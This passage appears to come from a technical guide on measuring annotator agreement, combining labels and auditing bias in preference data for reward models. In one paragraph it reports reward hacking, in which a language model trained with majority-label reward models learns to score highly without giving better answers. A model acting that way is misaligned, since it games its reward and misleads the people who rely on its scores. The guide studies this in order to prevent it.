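Weighted kappa was 0.896 for general prompts and 0.857 for multilingual ones, but the multilingual annotators may well have agreed just as closely. Their scores were closer to the middle of the scale, with a standard deviation of 1.70 against 2.04. This lowers the disagreement expected by chance, so the same amount of actual disagreement gives a lower kappa. If the multilingual annotators had differed from each other by as many points as the general ones, their kappa would have been about 0.85.

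### What agreement implies about accuracy

Agreement says nothing directly about whether the labels are right. A link exists only under strong assumptions. Suppose every comparison has one correct answer, every annotator finds it with the same probability p, and their mistakes are independent. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives:

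p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

With 73% agreement, the square root of 0.46 is 0.678 and p is 0.84. Each annotator would be right 84% of the time.

| Raw agreement | Implied accuracy of one annotator |
|---|---|
| 56% | 67% |
| 63% | 75% |
| 73% | 84% |
| 77% | 87% |
| 90% | 95% |

A model can match annotators more often than they match each other, although people often misread the agreement rate as a limit on how good a model can be. Under the formula's assumptions, a perfect model would match each annotator 84% of the time, while the annotators would match each other only 73% of the time. James also cites a warning against treating agreement as a ceiling for models.

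The most dangerous assumption is that annotators make mistakes independently, because agreement can't reveal errors they share. Suppose that in 10% of comparisons, every annotator is fooled by a confidently stated falsehood. For overall agreement to be 73%, annotators must agree on 70% of the remaining comparisons, which implies 82% accuracy there. Their accuracy over the whole set is then 73%, not the 84% that independent mistakes would imply.

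Comparisons also differ in difficulty. Overall agreement of 73% implies 84% accuracy if all comparisons are equally hard, but any mix of easy and hard ones lowers that figure. For example, if 40% are so easy that everyone gets them right, annotators agree on only 55% of the others, and average accuracy is 79%. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) shows that careful and careless annotators produce similar agreement rates when most comparisons are close calls, which makes agreement less useful for monitoring.

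The assumption that each question has one correct answer often fails too. Two annotators can disagree without either being wrong if they sensibly imagine different users. Pitis and colleagues mention agreement rates as low as about 65% on preference questions with two options.

Repeated judgments can help to separate inconsistency from lasting differences between people. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves a simple identity for this. It codes the answers to one comparison as 1 and −1 and gives each annotator a personal average over many repeats. Then:

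disagreement between two people − disagreement between one person's two answers = half the variance of the personal averages

If different annotators disagree 27% of the time and the same annotator's repeated answers differ 15% of the time, lasting differences between annotators account for the other 12 percentage points. This calculation assumes that people don't remember their first answer. If they do, they will look more consistent than they are, and the estimate of lasting differences will be too high.

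Since the variance can't be negative, the same identity implies that, on average, people can't agree with each other more than they agree with themselves on the same comparisons. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use stored information about a user, ten participants judged 75 comparisons again after three days. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of cases, or 73.9% when they had first called it much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but it suggests that training may not be able to raise agreement on personal preferences much above about 70%.

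### Intervals that resample whole prompts

An agreement rate estimated from a sample needs a margin of error. The usual formula treats every comparison as independent, but comparisons that share a prompt or a conversation are not independent. A typical HH-RLHF conversation contains about four comparisons.

A bootstrap that resamples whole prompts takes this into account:

1. Draw prompts at random, with replacement, until the new sample has as many prompts as the original. Each prompt brings all of its comparisons and judgments with it.
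2. Calculate the agreement coefficient for the new sample.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

When the data consists of conversations, the team should draw whole conversations. Lu and colleagues used this method on *PairPref*, drawing complete pairs of situations 5,000 times. Agreement on whether a preference applied was 99.25%, with an interval from 98.25% to 100%.

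Treating pairs from the same ranking as independent can make the margin of error much too small. Suppose annotators agree on 73% of 3,600 pairs, which come from 100 rankings of nine responses. The simple formula gives a margin of 1.5 percentage points. If agreement on two pairs from the same ranking has a correlation of 0.3, the 3,600 pairs contain only as much information as about 310 independent ones, and the margin is 4.9 points.

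Drawing single judgments would be worse still. *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient* (2022) explains that this breaks the link between answers to the same item, which is what alpha measures. According to *krippendorffsalpha* (2021), which describes a statistics package, even the standard bootstrap for alpha can produce 95% intervals so narrow that they contain the true value only 74% of the time. The 2022 paper found that the standard bootstrap works well when alpha is low and gets worse as alpha rises. Raw preference data usually has low alpha, so the problem mainly affects filtered labels and clear-cut checks.

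Resampling prompts doesn't show whether other annotators would have answered differently. Early in the HH-RLHF project, roughly 20 workers produced about 80% of the data, so replacing a few of them could have changed the results. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) studied how many people should rate each item to compare two models reliably. Accounting for each rater's habits across items raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 on one safety dataset and from 9 to 20 on a toxicity dataset. Most preference projects can't afford that many raters, but they can at least recalculate agreement without each of their most active annotators in turn.

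### How many comparisons to label more than once

If agreement is near 73% and each prompt has one comparison, the required number follows from the margin of error:

| Margin for raw agreement | Margin for kappa | Comparisons to label twice |
|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | ±0.10 | 300 |
| ±3 points | ±0.06 | 840 |
| ±2 points | ±0.04 | 1,900 |

Ana and Ben's 100 comparisons are far too few for a precise estimate of agreement, since the interval for their kappa of 0.46 runs from about 0.28 to 0.63. In a project with 20,000 comparisons, labeling 840 of them twice adds only 4% to the number of judgments. A team that wants separate figures for each language or topic needs 840 double-labeled comparisons for each. Teams should choose these comparisons at random, because a sample of difficult cases would understate agreement, and should vary which annotators they pair.

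For the rest of the training data, one label each is often a better use of money than two labels for half as many comparisons. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) measured how well a few people's labels predict the answers of a larger group, using datasets of emotions in conversation. A second label on an item improved the predictions only about a third as much as the first. At all 15 budgets tested, spreading labels over more items did better than concentrating them on fewer, significantly so in 14. The paper warns against treating this as a universal rule, and results for emotion labels may not carry over to preferences. But *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a theoretical result by Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt that supports the same approach for two-way comparisons, under certain assumptions and with a large enough budget.

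Several labels per comparison are worth the cost for test sets and for research on disagreement itself. If a benchmark's labels are right 84% of the time, a perfect reward model scores 84%, and the label errors can hide the difference between two good models.

### Why no threshold works everywhere

Many guides give cutoffs for kappa. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, calls a value above 0.6 generally acceptable and one above 0.8 strong. These cutoffs come from conventions that statisticians proposed decades ago for other kinds of data. *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*, a 1996 paper by Jean Carletta that helped to popularise kappa in language research, repeated Krippendorff's caveat that the acceptable level depends entirely on how the labels will be used.

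The caveat matters for preference data. The same 100 judgments had a kappa of 0.27 or 0.76 depending on how the labels were coded, so they would fail a cutoff of 0.6 under one coding and pass it under the other. Random answers produced an agreement figure above 0.8 after filtering. A team could also raise its figure by comparing responses from a strong model and a very weak one, although a reward model usually learns more from close comparisons.

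How much agreement is enough depends just as much on the purpose of the labels. Labels with 73% agreement were good enough to train InstructGPT but would make a poor benchmark. In descriptive projects, low agreement is itself a finding.

An agreement figure is easier to judge alongside other figures from the same comparisons, such as how often annotators repeat their own answers or how often the researchers agree with each other. James mentions a proposal to replace fixed cutoffs with replication, in which a second group labels the same items and the team checks whether the results are similar. If a vendor contract requires a threshold, the team can set one from a pilot. The team should specify the coefficient, the coding and the treatment of ties, and apply the threshold only to unfiltered labels on a random shared sample.

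## Interpreting disagreement and combining labels

An agreement rate shows how often annotators differ, but not why. The reason matters, because a team should correct a mistake but has nothing to correct if one person likes short answers and another likes long ones. There are five main reasons:

| Reason | Example | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Error | An annotator overlooks a wrong date | Show annotators everyone's reasons and ask whether they still accept their own |
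| Underspecified prompt | A question about watering a cactus doesn't say where the plant is | Add the missing detail and collect new judgments |
| Taste | One person likes lists, another likes paragraphs | Repeat the comparison. People give the same answer again |
| Values | One person wants the model to refuse a request, another wants it to help | Repeat the comparison, then ask whether the other response would be acceptable for other users |
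| No settled preference | Both responses are ordinary greetings | Repeat the comparison. People change their answers |

Repeating a comparison can't separate taste from values, because both produce stable answers. Asking annotators whether they would mind other users getting the response they rejected gives a rough indication. Someone who likes lists probably wouldn't mind others getting paragraphs, while someone who considers a response dangerous probably would mind others getting it. Annotators can also disagree consistently because they interpret "helpful" differently.

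### Separating errors from valid differences

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues tested the method for finding errors in *VariErr NLI* (2024). Four annotators labeled 500 pairs of sentences by whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each label in a sentence. At least a month later, they saw all the explanations, including their own, without names and judged which ones made sense. The researchers counted a label as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

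One text said that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and annotators were asked whether they can cost as much as $5. One annotator answered yes but later rejected their own explanation, as did everyone else. Another saw a contradiction and later withdrew that answer, although two colleagues found the explanation for it convincing. The two who answered "neither" stood by their answers.

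Annotators accepted 89% of their own explanations, even though the researchers had picked items known to divide people. By this standard, 15% of the distinct labels were errors. The method is imperfect because people can defend a mistake or give up a reasonable answer after reading someone else's. A preference project that already stores written reasons could use it only on comparisons where annotators disagree.

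### Ten causes of diverging preferences

Zhang and colleagues, who found diverging preferences in 39% of MultiPref comparisons and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, also looked for the causes. They identified ten, in four classes:

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| | Format | 20% | 32% |
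| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| | The model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| | Two ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations and other faults in a response | 14% | 24% |

The percentages add up to more than 100% because a disagreement can have several causes. Length was the most common. For example, MultiPref annotators disagreed over whether a question about gold and silver necklaces deserved a 53-word answer or a 356-word one. Most of the disagreements came from individual preferences rather than annotator error. Even the last row isn't all annotator error, because people can notice the same fault and disagree about how serious it is.

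The exact percentages are less certain. The researchers developed the list on 100 diverging comparisons from each dataset, and three of them tested it on 50 more, with moderate agreement. They also inferred the causes from the texts without asking the annotators, so a random choice between two responses of different lengths could look like a disagreement about verbosity.

Reward models score two responses almost as far apart when annotators are divided this way as when they agree. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict the combined HelpSteer2 ratings. When annotators agreed on the better response, the model's scores for the two responses differed by 1.57 points on average. When some annotators significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other, the average difference was still 1.34 points. A language model trained on such scores learns to favor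 one side's preference almost as strongly as if all the annotators had agreed.

### When an answer isn't a preference

Ghafouri and colleagues question whether all these answers express preferences in the first place. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. The paper sorts annotators' answers into four categories:

| Category | What happens | Suggested treatment |
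|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no preference but has to answer | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The person forms a preference on the spot from whatever stands out | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The person misreads the task, or the task is faulty | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The answer reflects a real attitude, though perhaps not a fully formed one | Train on it |

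In the PRISM dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases where the same person had rated near-identical material more than once. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of these cases (20%), but only 65 of the 136 had identical responses. In the other 71, the person may have noticed a real difference.

In 44 cases, the prompt, response and model were the same but the scores were inconsistent. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classified 25 of these cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine preference. These figures don't show how common each category is, because the cases were selected for their inconsistent scores. The classification depended partly on whether the researchers thought anyone could have a stable preference about the content.

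In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. When two prompts made the same request in different words, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. But there were only three such pairs of prompts, and one researcher had judged them equivalent. The average ratings for the two reactor prompts differed by 15 points, so annotators as a group may have seen a difference in meaning.

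The most striking result is that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts. More consistent annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, so the inconsistency doesn't simply cancel out. This analysis measured inconsistency by how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, compared with random sets of that person's ratings:

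inconsistency ratio = variance within a theme / expected variance in a random set

Suppose one annotator rates every privacy prompt 80 and every finance prompt 20. The variance within each theme is zero, so this person looks perfectly consistent. Another annotator separates mild from serious cases, giving ratings of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 in both themes. This person's ratio is about 1, which the paper interprets as weak or absent preferences. The filter may therefore remove people who judge each prompt on its merits. Removing any group of annotators would also reverse some close votes.

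All of this evidence comes from ratings, much of it compared across similar prompts, rather than from repeated choices between the same two responses, so it does not show that 18.6% of preference labels are unreliable. The researchers say it is still unknown whether this kind of filtering improves reward models. But their basic point is sound and complements the list of ten causes. A pair of responses can contain a good reason to disagree even if the people who judged it had no settled preference.

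### Measuring self-consistency

The direct way to find out is to show annotators some of their earlier comparisons again, without telling them, and count how often the answers match. *How Humans Help LLMs* gives a simple model:

P(same answer) = 1/2 + η × (1 − δ) / 2

Here η is the share of comparisons that the annotator judges carefully, and δ is how often a careful annotator still answers at random. If η is 0.9 and δ is 0.1, the answers should match 90.5% of the time.

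A match rate of 80% means that η × (1 − δ) is 0.6. The annotator might read every comparison but have no firm preference in 40% of them, or always have a firm preference but read only 60% of the comparisons. Gold items can distinguish these two cases, because an attentive annotator should still get those right.

Repeated comparisons check annotators only against their own earlier answers, so unusual taste doesn't count against anyone. In the paper's calculations, an expert would have to check 100–500 comparisons per annotator on three of the four datasets to detect carelessness reasonably well. Repeats did better over a wide range of sample sizes, provided that careful annotators rarely change their minds. They change their minds more often on close calls, so teams should compare annotators on repeats of similar difficulty. With 50 repeats and a match rate of 80%, the margin of error is about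 11 percentage points.

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators saw some pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order. Their ratings changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average on a five-point scale. Reversing the order also reveals annotators who favour a position. Someone who always clicks on the first response will match their earlier choice 100% of the time if the order stays the same and 0% if it is reversed. Repeating half the comparisons in the original order and half in reverse distinguishes this habit from indecision.

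A team can also ask all five annotators of one divided comparison to judge it again. If they were all guessing, all five would repeat their first answers only 1 time in 32, so five repeated answers are good evidence of a stable disagreement. But among 1,000 comparisons where all five guessed, about 31 would show the same result by chance.

Some signs of indecision can be detected without having annotators label the same item twice. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) suggests looking for cycles, where someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A person who guesses at random will produce a cycle in a quarter of triples on average. The check only works if annotators use the same criterion for all three pairs and judge each pair separately, because a ranking can't contain cycles. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that going back and forth between two responses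 at least twice was more common among annotators who disagreed. Rereading in general was more common among those who agreed, so a long reading time alone doesn't indicate indecision.

### Five ways to combine the same judgments

The cactus comparison had scores of −2, −1, −1, 1 and 2, where negative numbers favour response 1. Common rules turn them into quite different labels:

| Rule | Calculation | Label |
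|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Three votes to two | Response 1 is better |
| Median | The middle score is −1 | Response 1 is slightly better |
| Rounded mean | −0.2 rounds to 0 | Tie |
| Three closest judgments | −2, −1 and −1 average −1.33, which rounds to −1 | Response 1 is slightly better |
| Soft label | Three of five people prefer response 1 | 0.6 for response 1 |

A majority vote ignores preference strength, while a mean lets a few strong preferences offset several weak ones. The three-closest rule, which Wang and colleagues used for HelpSteer2-Preference, treats outlying answers as mistakes. It gives no label for scores such as −3, −1, 2 and 3, because even the closest three span four points.

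A soft label is the share of annotators who prefer a response, and it keeps the division in the training data. If d is the score of response 1 minus that of response 2, the loss for the cactus comparison is:

loss = −0.6 × log sigmoid(d) − 0.4 × log sigmoid(−d)

This loss is lowest when d is 0.41, where the model predicts that 60% of people will prefer response 1. With a majority label, the loss keeps falling as d grows, so training pushes the model towards certainty. Using all five judgments as separate training pairs has the same effect on average as the soft label.

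Soft labels don't always give better benchmark scores. Fang, Han and colleagues compared them with majority labels in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. PPE-P is a benchmark of human preferences.

| Training data | Labels | RewardBench | PPE-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Soft | 71.7% | 59.3% |
| | Majority | 75.9% | 57.1% |
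| HelpSteer3 | Soft | 79.4% | 60.9% |
| | Majority | 77.7% | 60.3% |

Majority labels performed clearly better in only one case, on RewardBench after training on MultiPref. But when the researchers used the MultiPref reward models for reinforcement learning, the model trained on majority labels soon led to reward hacking, where the language model learns to score highly without giving better answers. The model trained on soft labels was more resistant to this. Soft labels are therefore the safer default when several people have judged each comparison, although this test used another reward model to measure answer quality.

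### Dawid-Skene: weighting annotators by their estimated accuracy

All of these rules ignore who gave each answer. A method that Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979 estimates annotators' accuracy and the correct labels at the same time. *DAiSEE* (2016), which used it to label videos of people for boredom and engagement, describes four steps:

1. Estimate the correct label for each item from all annotators' answers, for example by majority vote.
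2. Compare each annotator's answers with these labels to calculate error rates.
3. Estimate the labels again, taking the error rates into account.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle.

For two options, *SkillAggregation* (2024) gives a formula for step 3:

P(response 1 is better) = L1 / (L1 + L2)

L1 is the probability of everyone's answers if response 1 is better, and L2 is their probability if response 2 is better. Suppose step 2 gave the three annotators who chose response 1 for the cactus accuracies of 70%, 70% and 55%, and the two who chose response 2 accuracies of 80% each. Then:

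- L1 = 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.55 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.011
- L2 = 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.45 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.026

The probability that response 1 is better is only 29%, so two more accurate annotators outweigh three others. This is useful if the question has a correct answer and some people are careless. (The full method estimates separate error rates for each option, so it can also correct for someone who chooses response 1 too often.)

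The trouble is that the accuracies come from agreement with other annotators, which *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) compares to a popularity contest for labels. Suppose five careful annotators judge 100 comparisons. They all agree on 80, but in the other 20, three always prefer the shorter response and two always prefer the longer one. The majority vote in step 1 favours the shorter response in all 20, so step 2 gives the two dissenters an accuracy of 80%. If the other three have an accuracy of 99%, step 3 gives:

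- L1 (shorter is better) = 0.99³ × 0.2² = 0.039
- L2 (longer is better) = 0.01³ × 0.8² = 0.00000064

The method estimates a 99.998% probability that the shorter response is better. It has turned a stable 60/40 difference in taste into near certainty, and the team may wrongly conclude that two good annotators need more training. The method assumes that annotators make mistakes independently, but people who share a taste disagree with the majority on the same comparisons.

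*Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) proposes a model that predicts each annotator's answers separately. On seven subjective tasks, it did as well as or better than models trained in the usual way. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) argues that high agreement requires teams to remove dissenting annotators or labels. Detailed guidelines can also raise agreement, so the claim is too strong in general, but it describes what happens in this example.

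### Bradley-Terry with annotator reliability

Reliability can also be part of the formula that turns choices into scores. In *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026), Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues use this version:

P(annotator prefers A to B) = sigmoid(β × (r(A) − r(B)))

Each annotator has a reliability β between −1 and 1. If A scores 2 points higher than B, an annotator with a β of 1 should choose A 88% of the time, and one with a β of 0.5 should choose it 73% of the time. An annotator with a β of 0 is guessing, and one with a β of −1 should choose A only 12% of the time.

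The algorithm alternates between estimating the responses' scores and each annotator's reliability, β. An annotator who usually chooses responses with high scores gets a positive β, and one who usually chooses responses with low scores gets a negative β. A negative β reverses the annotator's votes, so each vote for A lowers A's score.

A negative reliability reverses a person's votes, which can correct the data of someone who read the scale backwards. But suppose the responses differ only in length, and three people always choose the shorter one while two always choose the longer one. The formula fits perfectly if short responses score higher and the two dissenters have negative reliabilities. Their sincere votes for long responses then count as votes for short ones, whereas a majority vote would only overrule them.

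The formula fits equally well if long responses score higher and the other three people are the unreliable ones. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) points out that changing the sign of every score and every reliability leaves the probabilities the same. The votes alone can't show which group to trust, so the answer depends on the algorithm's starting values or on outside evidence such as gold items.

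Cai and Li describe a similar problem with attentiveness. If users choose model A's answers 60% of the time, they could all be attentive and prefer A in 60% of cases. They could also always prefer A but pay attention only 20% of the time and choose at random otherwise, since 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 50% is also 60%.

These methods suit questions with verifiable answers. Before using one on matters of taste, a team should check whether annotators with low or negative reliabilities give the same answers when they judge the same items again, because someone who guesses will often change their answers, while someone in a consistent minority will repeat them. A program should not reverse an annotator's votes until someone has asked the annotator how they read the scale.

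### Reward models that predict a distribution

Soft labels record how annotators were split, but an ordinary reward model can only represent a split by giving the two responses similar scores. It therefore can't distinguish a pair that nobody cares about from one where people have strong but opposite preferences. Distributional reward models predict how much people's opinions of a response vary, as well as its average score.

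Zhang and colleagues built a version in which each response's score has an average and a variance. The difference between two responses' scores then follows a bell curve. Differences of less than 0.5 count as ties, those from 0.5 to 1.5 as slight preferences and larger ones as significant preferences. Suppose A's average is 0.2 points higher than B's. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.3, about 83% of annotators should call the comparison a tie. If the standard deviation is 2, only 20% should, while 26% should significantly prefer A and 20% should significantly prefer B.

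The researchers tested how well such models could tell strongly divided comparisons from ones with high agreement. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. On MultiPref, the ordinary Bradley-Terry model was right 46% of the time and the new model 62%, though both predicted annotators' preferences about equally well. On HelpSteer2, a model that predicted how many annotators would give each rating from 1 to 5 was right 65% of the time. These models can help find comparisons worth checking, but they make too many mistakes to replace repeated judgments.

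Fang and colleagues add that two-way choices alone can't determine the variances, because doubling every average and every standard deviation leaves the predicted choices the same. They solve this by asking whether each response passes a low and a high standard, much like calling it bad, normal or good. If these standards are at 0 and 2 points, and 84% of people think a response passes the low one and 50% the high one, its average and standard deviation must both be 2.

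With MultiPref as the training data, one version of this raised accuracy on RewardBench from 71.7% to 80.4%. But the additional labels came from an AI model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so part of the gain may come from that model's training. On PPE-P, the same version scored 58.2%, slightly below the ordinary model with soft labels. Picking responses by a cautious score, which subtracts a penalty for high variance, also gave better results. This score favours answers that few people object to, so a team should decide whether it wants that.

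A bell curve has only one peak, so it can't represent the ratings of a response that half of the annotators love and half hate. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a model that can predict several peaks. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that its model's predictions had several peaks more often when the HelpSteer2 ratings were more polarised.

### When to drop, keep or relabel a divided pair

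| Reason for the division | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Relabel after a review | Relabel, or drop if doubts remain |
| Underspecified prompt | Add the missing context and relabel | The same |
| Taste | Keep with a soft label | Drop, or test whether the model predicts the division |
| Values | Set a written policy and relabel, or keep each view separate | Drop, unless the test is about that policy |
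| No settled preference | Treat as a tie or drop | Drop |
| Unknown | Collect more judgments, or keep with a soft label | Drop |

Dropping every divided pair from the training data is simple, but the drawback is that the remaining pairs tend to have obvious differences. In an early experiment, Gooding and Mansoor (*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2023) trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 comparisons from OpenAI's summarization study: those with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a balanced mixture and a random sample. The mixture produced the most accurate model, and the lowest-agreement set produced by far the least accurate.

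The models also learned different things. The high-agreement model's scores correlated much more strongly with experts' ratings of factual consistency than the mixed model's did (0.75 against 0.35). For relevance, the mixed model did better (0.74 against 0.51). The study covered only one task and used older models, and a vote of 11 to 11 gives almost no basis for choosing a winner. The results support keeping some divided pairs, but not training mainly on them.

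A test set that includes pairs on which annotators disagree can penalise a model for a reasonable answer. Zhang and colleagues used a distributional reward model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges the answers. In 21 of them, the disagreement was about whether to comply or refuse, and the judge always favoured complying. In 6 others, a model asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request, and that model lost in 5 of them.

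For the cactus comparison, the team should first replace the judgment that took four seconds and ask the person who used the old guidelines to judge again under the current ones. If annotators still disagree, their written reasons suggest that the prompt is the problem, since some wanted a fixed schedule and others wanted advice for any cactus. The team could add "I'm a beginner and want a simple schedule" to the prompt and collect new judgments, storing the result as a separate comparison. If the original prompt can't change, a soft label describes the judgments better than a single winner does.

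## Auditing annotators for systematic bias

Suppose three annotators judge the same 1,000 comparisons and always choose the longer response. Their agreement and self-consistency are perfect, and the Dawid-Skene method would rate all three as fully accurate. But if the shorter response was correct in 300 comparisons, 30% of the training pairs have the wrong label. Collecting more judgments partly cancels out random errors, but these errors all favor the longer response, so adding a fourth annotator with the same habit wouldn't change any labels.

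Annotators are biased towards a feature if it affects their choices when, under the project's standard, it shouldn't. Under the HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines, for example, choosing the shorter of two equally good responses is correct. Under guidelines that don't mention length, the same habit is a bias, and in a survey of people's tastes, it is part of what the survey measures. Favouring a response because of its position on the screen is a bias under any sensible standard.

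A consistent preference in the totals also doesn't prove that annotators are biased, because the responses they prefer may be better. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for AI judges, people chose the longer response in 60.2% of comparisons. Some of that preference may be sound judgment, since longer answers often contain more useful information. The AI judges chose the longer response in 64.9% of the same comparisons. Differences in the responses can't explain this gap, since both groups saw the same pairs, but the gap doesn't show whether people or the AI judges weighed length correctly.

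### A position test on HelpSteer2-Preference

Without the comparisons that had an overall score of zero, Response 2's lead of 41.6% to 36.5% in HelpSteer2-Preference becomes a share of:

41.6 / (41.6 + 36.5) = 53.3%

With 7,118 decided pairs and no lean, the share would have a standard error of 0.5 / √7118, or 0.59 percentage points. The actual share is about 3.3 points from an even split, which is 5.5 standard errors. A lean that large would occur by chance in fewer than one in ten million datasets.

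Something other than chance favoured Response 2, but it could be the annotators' habit or the placement of stronger models in second place. Two details in the figures of Wang and colleagues point in different directions:

- **Ratings.** Response 2 also had the higher helpfulness rating more often (39.3% against 33.9%). This fits uneven placement, although annotators had both responses in front of them when they rated each one, so the order could have affected the ratings too.
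- **Strength.** Response 2 won 55.6% of the slight preferences but only 51.6% of the stronger ones. A better model should also win more of the clear decisions, whereas a habit of choosing the last response read should matter most in close calls.

The code comparisons in HelpSteer3-Preference lean the other way, towards Response 1. Their mean score is −0.128, more than six standard errors from zero. Wang and colleagues describe position bias in the dataset as low because the means are small relative to the standard deviation of the scores. This shows that the lean is small, but not that it arose by chance. Scale AI supplied the annotators for both datasets. If they generally favoured the response they read last, the code comparisons should have leaned towards Response 2 as well, so uneven placement probably explains at least one of the two results.

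*PerSo* (2026), a benchmark of social intelligence in persuasion, has this problem. Its human annotators saw most of the correct answers in second place, so how often they chose the first or second answer partly reflects how often they were right.

### Random order and reversed repeats

A team can avoid the ambiguity by having a program randomize the order of the responses for each annotator and record it. Each model's response then appears first about as often as second, so any preference for one position beyond what chance would explain must come from the annotators.

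The program has to shuffle the responses before people judge them. In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues randomly swapped the stored responses in seven public datasets to avoid position bias. This keeps a model from learning the position, but it doesn't correct choices annotators made because of it. It also makes the recorded split between first and second responses close to 50%, however biased the annotators were. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people preferred the second response almost exactly 50% of the time in randomised data, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred it more than 60% of the time. The human figure is evidence against position bias only if people saw the responses in the randomised order.

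Reversed repeats are a more direct test, because each annotator judges the same comparison in both orders. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which reran political science studies with an AI judge, notes that a design with a single order can't identify a position effect. Here is an invented result for 400 comparisons with two buttons:

| Answers in the two orders | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Same response both times | 300 |
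| Second position both times | 64 |
| First position both times | 36 |

Annotators changed their preferred response in 100 of the 400 comparisons (25%), but not all of these changes are position bias, because someone who guesses also picks the same position twice about half the time. Guesses should split evenly between the positions, but annotators picked the second position twice in 64 of these comparisons and the first position twice in 36, which is 2.8 standard errors from an even split. Across all 800 judgments, the second position won 428 (53.5%), almost the same lean as in HelpSteer2-Preference. Differences between the responses can't explain the lean here, because each response appeared once in each position.

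If annotators can report ties, the team needs more categories for comparing their judgments of the same pair in both orders. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) separates strict reversals, where a judge picks the same position in both orders, from cases where the judge reports a tie in only one order. It counts ties in both orders as consistent. Four AI judges that had to choose a winner made strict reversals in 24% to 53% of pairs.

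A position effect can also change with the task. The judge in *JEV versus LLMs* reversed its choice in 8.8% of pairs in one study and 8.5% in another, but leaned towards the second position only in the first study. A team should therefore test annotators separately on, say, code and creative writing.

Random order keeps position bias from favouring any model, but judgments decided by position still carry no information about quality. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examined AI models that chose between texts shown in both orders. In the median run, position decided 40% of the items. At that rate, a response that would win 80% of its comparisons without position bias will win only 68% (0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50%).

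### A regression with several features

Logistic regression can estimate several leans at once. The team codes each feature as the response shown second minus the one shown first, and fits:

P(second response chosen) = sigmoid(position + a × length + b × formatting + c × correctness)

The coefficients below are invented. The last column leaves position out of the other three rows.

| Term | Coding | Coefficient | Chance that the second response wins |
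|---|---|---|---|
| Position | The same for every comparison | 0.10 | 52% if the responses are alike |
| Length | Extra words, in hundreds | 0.40 | 60% with 100 extra words |
| Formatting | 1 if only the second has lists or headings, −1 if only the first does | 0.30 | 57% if only the second has them |
| Correctness | 1 if only the second is correct, −1 if only the first is | 1.20 | 77% if only the second is correct |

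Correctness has the largest coefficient, but 300 extra words add 3 × 0.40 = 1.20, enough to cancel it. These annotators would choose a wrong answer as often as a correct one if the wrong answer were 300 words longer. If it also had headings, they would choose it 57% of the time.

The model should also adjust the position and length coefficients for each annotator. If the adjustments for length have a standard deviation of 0.30, about two thirds of annotators have a length coefficient between 0.10 and 0.70, and about 9% prefer shorter responses. With a standard deviation of 0.05, almost everyone would prefer longer responses to a similar degree, and the guidelines would be a more likely cause than any individual. A mixed-effects model, which estimates all the adjustments together, pulls the estimates for annotators with few judgments towards the average, so that five judgments don't make someone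 look extreme by chance.

Movva and colleagues fitted such a model to Community Alignment, a Meta dataset with 3,603 annotators in five countries. Annotators differed most in whether they preferred paragraphs or lists. The average coefficient for paragraphs was −0.37, a clear preference for lists, but the standard deviation between annotators was 0.42. An estimated 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs, which the average alone would not show.

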